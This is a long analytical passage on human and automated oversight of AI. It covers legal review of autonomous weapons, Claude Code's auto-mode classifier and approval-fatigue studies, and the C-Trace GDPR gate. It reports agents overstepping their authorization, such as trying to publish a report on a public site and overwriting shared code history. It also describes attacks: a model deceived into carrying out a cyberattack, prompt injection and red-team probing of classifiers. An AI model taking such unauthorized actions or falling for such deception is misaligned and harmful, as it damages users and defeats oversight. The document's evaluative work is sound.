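Wood and Hamilton explain that small changes to the data or the training process can shift a model's behavior in significant ways that are hard to trace. A reviewer therefore needs fresh test results for each version, and testing can take longer than the developer needs to build the next one. By the time a reviewer finds a defect, the developer may have built several later versions on the defective one, and all of them need rework. More lawyers would not help much, because a lawyer cannot judge whether a weapon is indiscriminate until tests show what it hits by mistake.

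Two Dutch military scholars, Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, similarly question in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) whether the reviews required by Article 36 can adequately deal with systems that adapt, and so may act differently after the review. Regulators of civilian AI have the same difficulty, which the EU AI Act handles by requiring reassessment after a substantial change.

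### Three proposals for the Army, and what they would cost

McKee and Colclough call the central office "a single point of failure" that cannot keep up with innovation at the front. They make three proposals but say little about the drawbacks, which are considerable.

One proposal would first let lawyers in the units carry out preliminary reviews. In peacetime, a brigade's lawyer would draft the review while the brigade was still experimenting with the weapon, and the central office would make the final decision. In combat, lower levels could approve more on their own. This puts the review close to the people who know what changed. But a brigade's lawyer is usually a generalist without a test range, and advises the commander who wants the weapon. Two brigades could also reach opposite conclusions about the same software.

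McKee and Colclough's second idea is to delegate some categories of review to the headquarters of a theater, the region where a war is being fought. The central office would approve a base system once, and lawyers in the theater would check modifications to it. McKee and Colclough want the Army to define a substantial modification more strictly and to settle when retraining needs a new review. Like Citigroup's limit on each order, a threshold for each change can miss the combined effect of many small ones. Ten updates, none substantial, could add up to a weapon that the central office never approved. Comparing every update with the originally approved version rather than the previous one would catch much of this drift.

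The last proposal keeps decisions centralized but gives them to a streamlined board that can set priorities and fast-track critical cases, with AI software to screen and rank requests. It is the easiest to adopt and changes the least. However, fast-tracking one request delays the others, and a dangerous modification that the software ranks as routine would be reviewed last.

None of the three makes testing any faster. To address this, Wood and Hamilton would place military legal and operational advisers inside defense firms, where they would advise whenever the company asked. Evidence for the review would then accumulate during development instead of after it. However, an adviser who helped shape a design may find it hard to reject later, and a company can choose not to ask. The panel described in *Gaps and Seams* observed that private firms generally do not concentrate on the law of war,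 and suggested writing compliance with it into contracts, which do not depend on the firm's goodwill.

### The lawyer at the commander's side

Additional Protocol I also requires that commanders have access to legal advisers. The United States rejects many of the protocol's provisions but has not objected to this one. Those who plan an attack must verify that the target is military and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. They may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

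Suppose analysts believe that a warehouse holds ammunition. A military lawyer asks how they know, who lives next door, and whether it is feasible to put fewer of those people at risk by using a smaller bomb or striking at night. Then she advises on whether the remaining harm is excessive. "Feasible" and "excessive" are both standards. The commander decides whether to strike and is responsible for that decision.

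Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* reports a 2021 account of targeting discussions by General Mike Murray, who commanded troops in Afghanistan and later led Army Futures Command. The officers responsible for intelligence, operations and fire support stood around a map with the command's lawyer, who "always got a say", and the discussion usually took some time. Murray expected chances for such discussions to be "few and far between" in future wars. In an exercise the previous autumn, Army software had passed targets from satellite images to artillery units in "tens of seconds" instead of "tens of minutes", though a person still approved each order to fire.

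Murray also asked whether one person could make a hundred separate decisions about a swarm of a hundred incoming drones. At 30 seconds each, the decisions would take 50 minutes. He thought people might have to leave them to automation, and noted that the Army already uses guns that fire automatically at incoming rockets and shells. An incoming drone has nobody aboard, so most of the lawyer's questions about the warehouse do not arise. Misidentification is still a risk. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries in automated mode mistakenly killed three American and British pilots. Murray wanted a person involved in decisions to use lethal force against people.

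Targeting software has since come to play a larger part in decisions about people. At the hearing Oliverio covered, held by a human rights commission of the US Congress, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," and doubted that a person supervising several systems would have the time or information to challenge a wrong recommendation.

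In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV, a new chapter foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that the speed of future wars may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official replied that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the chapter, which is about the future.

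A human reviewer may be able to do little to check an AI-generated list of targets. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes a reviewer who cannot read all the intelligence the system processed, so she checks that the targets look like the kind she expects and flags obvious errors. That check is valuable, but she cannot determine from it whether the system's reasoning was right. The piece cites reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israeli operators in Gaza, under pressure to strike quickly, approved targets from an AI system called Lavender without being able to meaningfully verify them. The shortfall in legal review is hard to measure because there are few public figures on how many targets such systems produce or how many lawyers are available to review them.

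Oversight by people who lack the skill to understand the work is a problem older than AI. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems and had Americans, known as digital escorts, enter the engineers' changes. ProPublica reported in 2025 that many escorts lacked the skill to understand what they were entering.

Lawyers could instead review the instructions a system receives before an attack. This is another form of category approval, and it works only while the category stays clear. Under Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the approval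 lets the drones hunt for the tanks one by one, and the drones will have acted before a lawyer can consider the question.

The commander remains responsible in any case. In 1946 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to control troops who committed war crimes. The panel in *Gaps and Seams* concluded that commanders who use autonomous AI must watch for signs that it is behaving in unintended ways and decide in real time whether using it is still lawful. Commanders would therefore have to make a legal judgement when they have the least time for it.

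### Oktenli's argument for building authority into the weapon

Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, argues in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that Directive 3000.09 requires designers to make room for human judgment, but that nothing built into the system guarantees anyone exercises it before the weapon acts. He identifies three gaps.

Review latency is the delay between a system's action and a person's ability to respond. If a weapon acts by default while someone watches, it acts without authority in anything it finishes before that person can intervene, and the commander is responsible for the consequences of a decision he or she never made.

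Individually harmless steps can add up to harm, as Kaptein and colleagues argue about agents that handle company data. An autonomous weapon may take hundreds of small steps a minute.

The third gap is that an enemy can get past a system's safeguards by deceiving it. Oktenli cites a cyberattack on about 30 organizations that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers persuaded a model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of the attack. A safeguard inside the model relies on the same false information as the model itself.

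He proposes a remedy for each gap. To deal with persuasion, he would enforce authority outside the model with a pre-action gate for weapons, placed at the point of action and preferably built into hardware that the model cannot control. To deal with latency, he would make the system pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorization does not arrive within a fixed time, so that no irreversible attack could start before it was authorized.

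The remaining remedy is to give a system less autonomy when the stakes are higher. A drone might reposition itself or collect more sensor data without asking, because these actions are low-stakes and reversible. A strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit authorization. The system would also hand control to a person whenever there was less reason to trust its inputs, or when its proposed action did not match its own assessment. For each request, the system would act, hand the decision to a person, hold or abort.

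The first two remedies address their gaps well. The third handles the problem of harmless steps poorly because it still grades actions one at a time. Suppose a drone chooses which sides of a building to film and then requests permission to strike it. Filming is reversible and needs no permission, but the person who authorizes the strike sees only what the drone filmed. If the drone never filmed the side with the school entrance, that person approves the strike without seeing the entrance, because of an earlier choice that nobody reviewed.

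Oktenli's gate also needs reliable facts. Moving it outside the model stops an enemy from manipulating it with arguments, but it still depends on a map or a sensor to show that a hospital stands next to the target, and the map can be out of date or the sensor wrong.

Oktenli reports no trial of his design. He does not estimate how long the pause should last, how many requests a commander could answer, or how often the system would abort a lawful strike. These numbers matter because requests in battle arrive in bunches. A commander with ten requests and one minute to answer them may read three, and the system would abort the other seven strikes before anyone had considered them.

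Stopping can also be dangerous. A commander who aborts a strike on a warehouse can usually try again, but if a ship's crew aborts the interception of an incoming missile, they may die. A rule that always ends in inaction therefore suits deliberate attacks much better than defense against incoming weapons.

### The case against waiting for a person

The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Hegseth, announcing a new command for autonomous warfare in September 2026, said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". Military planners describe a decision as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The Cipher Brief piece argues that AI can shrink the first two steps to almost nothing, but that a person at the third keeps the whole loop at human speed. If an adversary removes that person, its loop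 runs orders of magnitude faster, and the human step becomes a structural disadvantage as well as a safeguard for the side that keeps it.

The evidence comes mostly from cyber defense. The Zero Day Clock, a tracker maintained by a coalition of security researchers, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The coalition projects that it will fall to an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028. If a defender's software writes a repair in minutes but the repair then waits for human approval, the attack may come first.

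These figures do not carry over easily to strikes on people. The clock measures how fast attackers exploit flaws, which is a reason to speed up defense but not evidence that an army loses battles because a lawyer reviewed a planned attack. However, some adversaries may well have removed the person from the decision to strike. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous and that can reportedly find and strike targets without an operator.

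The piece proposes sorting decisions by whether their effects are reversible, contained and narrow, rather than recommending full autonomy. Software might repair a flaw in an isolated computer system without waiting for approval, since someone can undo a bad repair. A lethal strike is irreversible, so it needs a person who can really check it, even if that means slowing the system or narrowing what it does. Where a real check is impossible, the piece advises commanders to admit that the decision is autonomous and to place responsibility with the people who built the system, tested it and approved its use.

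The division is sound, and Oktenli and Murray draw similar lines. It is harder to apply, because whether an action is reversible depends on where it happens. If a faulty repair breaks an office computer, a technician can restore the old software the next morning with little lost. If the same repair shuts down a hospital's network for an hour, restoring the software does not undo any harm to patients during the outage.

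## Claude Code: approval by users and by a classifier

Mysyshyn doubts that an approval button demonstrates control. This is hard to test in war because armies publish so little about their targeting systems. It is easier to test in programming, where developers press such buttons frequently and companies that sell coding agents can count their responses. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first asked its user to approve each command. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model decides instead of the user, and in August it made this the default on several plans.

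### What users did with the prompts

When a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, it edits files and runs shell commands, typed instructions that can run any program or delete any file on the computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, by default, each edit and command originally needed the user's approval. Someone who started a large task and went to lunch could come back to find the agent still waiting for an answer.

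Users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve most of them too. The steps users took to avoid the prompts are better evidence of it. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

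Users also approved fewer actions individually as they gained experience, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber's summary of Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. People with fewer than 50 sessions let everything run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

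Anthropic's researchers concluded that a legal requirement to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells agents and so gains from that conclusion, but its data do show that users stop approving every action when they can. Watching an agent instead also has limits. A developer can interrupt a long series of file edits and restore the old version, but can't recall an email. Anyone running four sessions at once can watch at most one of them closely.

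Evidence from outside the company supports the idea of approval fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. The approval rate for human-written changes fell over the same period in the same projects, and the agents' changes did not get smaller. Some of the rise may reflect trust that the agents had earned, but the drop in comments suggests that reviewers were also looking less closely.

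Approval can fail for reasons other than reviewer fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and counts user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do (a few reports fall under both). For example, a prompt may name only a script, and a user who approves it approves whatever the script contains.

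The experiment cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* found that reviewers can catch more when they see fewer cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gets a similar result from a simulated reviewer who tires with each request. The simulation had no human subjects, so it does not show how many requests are best for real people.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code uses rules and a language model to screen actions before they take effect. A company's own prohibitions apply first. Other rules then settle the simple cases, so reading a file, for example, usually needs no check. A separate model, the classifier, examines most of the remaining actions. It reads the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into an approval. The classifier makes a quick first pass that leans toward blocking, then reasons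 at length only about the actions it flagged.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action does not run.

Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next. The agent with the quarterly report could easily try to publish its report the same way.

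Most blocks go back to the agent, so after a false block the agent usually just tries again. In the earlier escalation queue calculation, each false block took five minutes of a reviewer's time. However, the agent's next attempt may be just as objectionable, so Anthropic instructs Claude to look for a safer path and not to work around the refusal.

New sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode by default since 14 August. *Permission modes*, the product's documentation, now lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Other suppliers have made similar changes. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak justify the automated reviewer in Cursor, another coding tool, by noting that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

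### The March figures

Before releasing auto mode, Anthropic tested it on actions that Claude had attempted for the company's own employees. The gate wrongly blocked about 40 of 10,000 ordinary tool calls (0.4%). The company also collected 52 overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. The gate let nine of those (17%) through.

The classifier missed nine of 52 cases, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. For false blocks, measured on 10,000 cases, the interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic therefore knew much more precisely how often the classifier would block harmless work than how often it would fail to stop a dangerous action.

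The choice of cases adds uncertainty that the interval does not cover. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those actions may well be harder for a classifier to detect too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Lawyers face the same problem when an employee claims that her manager's instruction covered what she did, or when a business unit relies on old advice for a new deal. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's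 instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Under Claude Code's current documentation, a user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous for consent to count, and one approval normally covers one action. Careful lawyers would limit their written advice in much the same way.

Anthropic said in March that auto mode was an improvement over skipping the checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves each action by hand. It was unclear how many users do that, and the company tried to find out in the summer.

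### The August comparison

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Its announcement calls them professional testers in the text and developers in a chart caption. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved the command.

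The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands and missed 110.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change with session length. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but the low starting rate is at least as important, since five out of six testers approved a clearly dangerous command before they had seen many prompts. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the command, or cared little about a computer that was not theirs.

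That last possibility is the main reason not to assume that the 13.6% applies to working developers, who could lose their own code. But people also tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the study provides no way to tell which of these opposing effects was stronger.

The comparison also measures only missed dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the testers or for auto mode in this experiment. Its 0.4% false-block rate comes from a different set of actions five months earlier. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to judge than the March cases, where the classifier had difficulty working out what the user had agreed to.

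Anthropic also reported figures from real use, based on sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live production database. A model did the grading, and users had chosen their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews that Anthropic published the same day, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode whenever he works on production systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions contain the riskiest work, and some of the gap comes from that rather than from who approves the actions.

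### Tests by other people

Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells Claude Code, and users produce more when the agent stops less often. Its announcement also cites two outside organizations that it commissioned. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks to find where the classifier fails. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

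Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with the safeguards switched off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test mostly shows that these models resist such attacks by themselves and provides little evidence about the gate.

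Researchers not commissioned by Anthropic got much worse results on harder cases. In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code tasks that were deliberately vague about which systems to change or how much was at risk. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far (95% interval, 74% to 87%). This was partly because auto mode does not send every kind of action to the classifier, but even among the actions it examined, the classifier missed 70% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. In October, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran auto mode with other companies' models as agent and classifier. Of their test tasks, 14.8% still ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no approval.

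| Test | Cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 overeager actions from employees' sessions | 17% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands planted in a study | 11% |
| Apollo Research for Anthropic | Artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Actions that went too far on deliberately vague tasks | 81% |

The figures are compatible, as Ji and colleagues point out, because each test used a different kind of case. Auto mode does well when the command itself is clearly dangerous and badly when the answer depends on what the user meant. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, so a new test on vague tasks might produce better results. The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompting, but he notes that it still missed 11% of the planted commands and wants more independent confirmation.

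### Approving rules or plans in advance

Someone who doesn't want to decide on every action can also decide beforehand, either by setting standing rules or by approving a plan.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested standing rules on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group saw only the actions that a model escalated. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

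The people asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably because the prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient, and because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. The group with the escalating model blocked 53.9%. The model had escalated all seven excessive actions, so a person approved every one that went through.

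The group with standing rules did worst, at about 40%. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that came back to them. Their few "never" rules stopped everything they covered. Legal departments also write "ask" rules when they tell staff to "consult Legal" about a whole class of contracts. Category approval reduces the number of decisions only if the person who writes the rule chooses yes or no.

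Approving a plan falls between setting a standing rule and approving a single action. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and drafts a plan, but does not edit the user's code until the user accepts it. The user can change the plan, send it back, or accept it. After accepting it, the user can approve each edit by hand or leave the steps to auto mode.

Users take plans much more seriously than individual approval requests. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests. One reason may be that a plan gives them more information to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval prompts across products and finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information. The most common kind of prompt, a single line with the raw command, gives them the least.

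The 39% figure shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, which is more than the figures for single prompts show. It does not show how often users catch dangerous plans, because someone may send a plan back for using the wrong programming library or doing more than they wanted. Nobody has published a version of the planted-command study for plans, with a dangerous step slipped into an otherwise sensible list.

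A lawyer would also want to see the plan. Suppose the agent preparing the quarterly report first submits four steps: read the sales database, collect competitors' prices, draw charts, and email the distributor. A lawyer could read that in a minute, ask whether the report will name customers, and require a signed confidentiality agreement before the agent emails the distributor. She would review one document at normal reading speed, and the agent could then carry out the steps at its own speed.

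Her approval would cover only what the plan mentions. If the agent decides halfway through to send the figures to an outside charting service, nobody has reviewed that step. Catching such departures requires a check on each action, which auto mode adds to plan approval. The combination is sensible, but the lawyer still has to judge whether the plan is legal, because the check on each action does not assess that.

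### Danger and legality

The classifier's default rules concern damage, security and scope. According to Anthropic, it blocks mass deletion of cloud storage, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, changes to live production systems and the printing of passwords, among many other things. Several of these actions can also be illegal, but the rules do not test whether an action is legal, and the classifier does not establish the facts a lawyer would need to decide that.

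Suppose a company expects a lawsuit over a failed product, so American law requires it to preserve the relevant records. An engineer tells Claude to delete a named folder of old test results. The default rules stop Claude from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but a user can override that block by naming the exact files. The engineer has authority over the folder and wants it deleted, so the deletion is neither a mistake nor beyond the request. It is still unlawful because the company must preserve those records, which only the legal department knows.

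The classifier also blocks lawful actions. For example, it blocks overwriting a program's shared history by default because a colleague may lose work, even though doing so breaks no law if the company owns the program. A company therefore can't measure its legal violations by counting blocked actions.

The problem is harder with data. A company can list its own storage and services as trusted, and by default the classifier lets data flow to them. A developer might ask Claude to copy customers' support emails into trusted storage to build a marketing tool. The destination is approved and the user requested the copy, but the classifier cannot tell whether the customers ever agreed to have their emails used for marketing.

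Auto mode did not take away a legal check, since the earlier prompts never provided one. The developer who clicked "yes" was not a lawyer, saw only a command, and wanted the task finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends separating the roles, so that the person who oversees an agent does not benefit from approving its output. The developer does not meet that condition, and neither would a sales manager approving her own agent's emails.

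Lawyers can still influence what the agent does through its settings. Organizations can add rules that forbid an action or require a prompt, and these apply before the classifier reviews an action. Vorwerck reports that Garner Health, an American company with 550 employees, gave the agent to its whole staff, and that its platform engineering manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. A lawyer should insist on a rule like this rather than rely on an instruction typed into the conversation. The classifier enforces such instructions, but Anthropic warns that they can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, and recommends a rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

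Anthropic changes the default to manual mode for organizations that have turned on its configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. If hospital staff approve prompts as readily as Anthropic's testers did, this default would stop fewer dangerous commands than auto mode, even though asking a person seems more cautious. Neither mode determines whether the law allows anyone to open a patient's record.

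## Data-protection law written as checks on each agent action

Claude Code's classifier does not decide whether the law lets a company use a customer's email address for advertising. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents C-Trace, a pre-action gate built for such questions. C-Trace turns four duties in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, into conditions that a computer tests at every step an agent takes.

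Under data-protection law, a company that relies on a person's consent must have it before using the data. The company may use personal data only for purposes it has declared (purpose limitation), and it may use only the data those purposes need (data minimization). People can also require a company, with some exceptions, to delete the data it holds about them (the right to erasure).

Whether an action breaks one of these duties often depends on what happened before it. A marketing email, for example, may be lawful only if the customer has already agreed to receive it.

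### What the gate records

As the agent works, C-Trace records each step as an event, which can be a user message, an agent reply, a tool call, a tool result, a consent or an erasure request. It labels each event with the categories of personal data in it, such as an email address or a date of birth, and with the purposes it serves. Software finds the categories by searching the text of the messages and tool calls. The purposes come from a policy that the company writes beforehand, which assigns every tool to a purpose. C-Trace adds any other purpose stated in the customer's request.

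Kahani and colleagues use one example throughout, a customer-service agent for an online shop, adapted from a sample agent published by OpenAI. The shop declares three purposes: support, sales and marketing. The agent may use a customer's email address and order number for support and sales, but only the email address for marketing. The tool that looks up customers belongs to support, and the tool that sends promotional emails belongs to marketing.

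C-Trace tests each event against all four conditions before the event takes effect. It can let the event through, block it, or remove data that the purpose does not need and test again. Blocked events go into a separate log for a compliance reviewer, along with everything C-Trace let through.

### The four duties as formulas

In the formulas below, e₁, e₂ and so on are the events in order, C(e) is the set of data categories in event e, and Π(e) is the set of purposes that event serves. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ "there is", ∈ "is in", ∧ "and", ¬ "not" and ⇒ "implies". A dot marks a field that can hold any value.

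**Consent.** L is the list of purposes for which the company does not need consent, because it has a legitimate interest in them.

∀i, ∀c ∈ C(eᵢ), ∀p ∈ Π(eᵢ): processes(eᵢ, c) ∧ p ∉ L ⇒ ∃j < i: eⱼ = Consent(·, p, yes)

If an event uses personal data for a purpose that is not on the list, the record must already contain consent for that purpose.

Suppose a customer named Alice asks for a refund. The agent looks up her order and pays the money back. Both tool calls serve support, which is on the shop's list, so neither needs a recorded consent. Alice then writes that she consented to marketing yesterday and asks the agent to sign her up with her email address. Her message is event 8, and the agent's call to the marketing tool is event 9. C-Trace searches the first eight events for a recorded consent to marketing, finds none and blocks the call. It logs the condition, the event number, the category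 "email" and the decision.

Alice's claim makes no difference, because only the shop's own opt-in form or consent database can create a consent event. An attacker therefore cannot get the gate's approval just by claiming consent. If Alice did opt in yesterday but the shop failed to record her choice, the gate blocks a lawful email, which does the shop very little harm.

**Purpose limitation.** D is the set of purposes the company has declared.

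∀i, ∀p ∈ Π(eᵢ): p ∈ D

C-Trace requires every purpose of every event to be one the shop has declared. If Alice asks the agent to export her address to an analytics system, C-Trace blocks the export because the shop never declared analytics as a purpose.

**Data minimization.** N(p) is the set of data categories that the company has listed as necessary for purpose p.

∀i: eᵢ = ToolCall(·) ⇒ C(eᵢ) ⊆ ⋃ N(p), taken over all p ∈ Π(eᵢ)

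Here ⊆ means "lies within" and ⋃ means "everything in any of these sets", so a tool call may carry only data needed for at least one of its purposes. If a customer's message leads the agent to add a date of birth and a government identity number to a customer lookup, both fall outside the two categories of data allowed for support.

**Erasure.** The letter s stands for a person.

∀i, ∀j: eᵢ = Erasure(·, s) ∧ j > i ⇒ ¬discloses(eⱼ, s)

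Once a person has asked for erasure, no later event may disclose that person's identifier. If Alice asks for erasure at event 9 and the agent repeats her email address at event 11, event 11 breaks the condition.

### How the gate performed

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents: the shop assistant, an airline customer-service agent, one that reads medical records, and one that opens bank accounts. All four ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers set the agents up to carry out every request, so that the results would measure the gate and not the model's own refusals.

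Each agent handled 400 dialogues in which a user tried to cause a violation, 100 for each duty. Half of these came from a program that rewrote a few basic requests in different styles, such as role-play, false urgency or legal jargon. The other half opened with a prompt copied from published collections of attacks on language models and then named the tool to use. Each agent also handled 100 ordinary dialogues. In half of those, the customer volunteered personal details, which tested whether the gate would intervene unnecessarily.

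The researchers compared C-Trace with four alternatives. The first had no gate, and the second blocked steps at random. The third was a keyword filter that stopped any tool call containing a sensitive category of data, such as health or payment details. The fourth was Presidio, Microsoft's software for detecting personal data, set to block items such as passport and credit card numbers.

Without a gate, 1,033 of the 1,600 attack dialogues ended in a violation. The table shows totals for the four agents, calculated from the percentages that Kahani and colleagues report.

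| Type of violation | Happened without a gate | Missed by keyword filter | Missed by Presidio | Missed by C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use without consent | 318 | 313 | 311 | 0 |
| Undeclared purpose | 239 | 197 | 220 | 0 |
| Unnecessary data | 306 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Disclosure after erasure | 170 | 163 | 163 | 0 |

The keyword filter and Presidio failed on consent because neither has any memory of the conversation. The agent's call to the marketing tool contains Alice's email address and would look the same if she had opted in, so software that sees only that call has to block every marketing email or allow every one. Unnecessary data was easier to detect because it appears in the call itself. The keyword filter caught all of it, but also blocked 98% of ordinary requests to the bank's agent, which cannot open an account without a date of birth and an identity number. Random blocking was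 no better and stopped at least 72% of ordinary dialogues with every agent.

C-Trace blocked no ordinary dialogues and missed no violations. These scores assume that the software reads the data categories perfectly. Under that assumption, perfect scores are nearly guaranteed, because the test for whether an attack had succeeded used the same record and company policy as the gate. The result shows that the programmers coded the formulas correctly. Kahani and colleagues also wrote the policy in two other languages, one for auditors and one for a separate checking program, and the versions agreed on every record the researchers compared.

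Checking the conditions took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event on a laptop. At that speed, checking the 2,000 actions that the example company's 50 agents take each hour would need less than 4 milliseconds of computing. The figure covers evaluating the conditions. A more accurate method of detecting personal data than the simple text patterns in this test would take longer, and a language model might take a second or more.

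### When the software misreads the data

To test the effect of reading errors, Kahani and colleagues randomly deleted category labels from the gate's input and measured how many real violations it missed. In a separate run on ordinary dialogues, they added false labels and counted the false blocks. The table gives the worst result among the four agents at each error rate.

| Share of labels wrong | Highest miss rate | Highest false-block rate |
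|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

The consent condition doesn't protect personal data that the software fails to label. If the software doesn't recognize Alice's email address in the marketing call, the gate treats the event as containing no personal data, and the formula requires no consent.

At a false-block rate of 16%, a shop with 1,000 ordinary conversations a day would interrupt 160 of them.

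The test probably understates how uneven real errors would be. The researchers introduced errors at random, but real software tends to fail on particular things, such as addresses in a language it handles badly, and so may miss every violation involving them. The researchers also never corrupted the purpose labels, so the miss rate for undeclared purposes stayed at zero. Those labels can be wrong if a company assigns a tool to the wrong purpose or an agent uses a tool in a way its makers did not expect. Kahani and colleagues conclude that the gate's reliability depends more on reading the data correctly than on the policy logic, and they recommend that it fail closed when a high-risk category is uncertain.

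### Several agents and one shared record

C-Trace keeps a separate record for each conversation, but a company may run hundreds at once. Suppose Alice asks one session of the shop's agent to erase her data, while another session has already loaded her details to prepare a list for a supplier. The second session's record contains no erasure request, so the agent can send her address to the supplier without breaking any of the four conditions.

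Kaptein and colleagues propose checks with a wider view. They define a policy as a function of four things:

f(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

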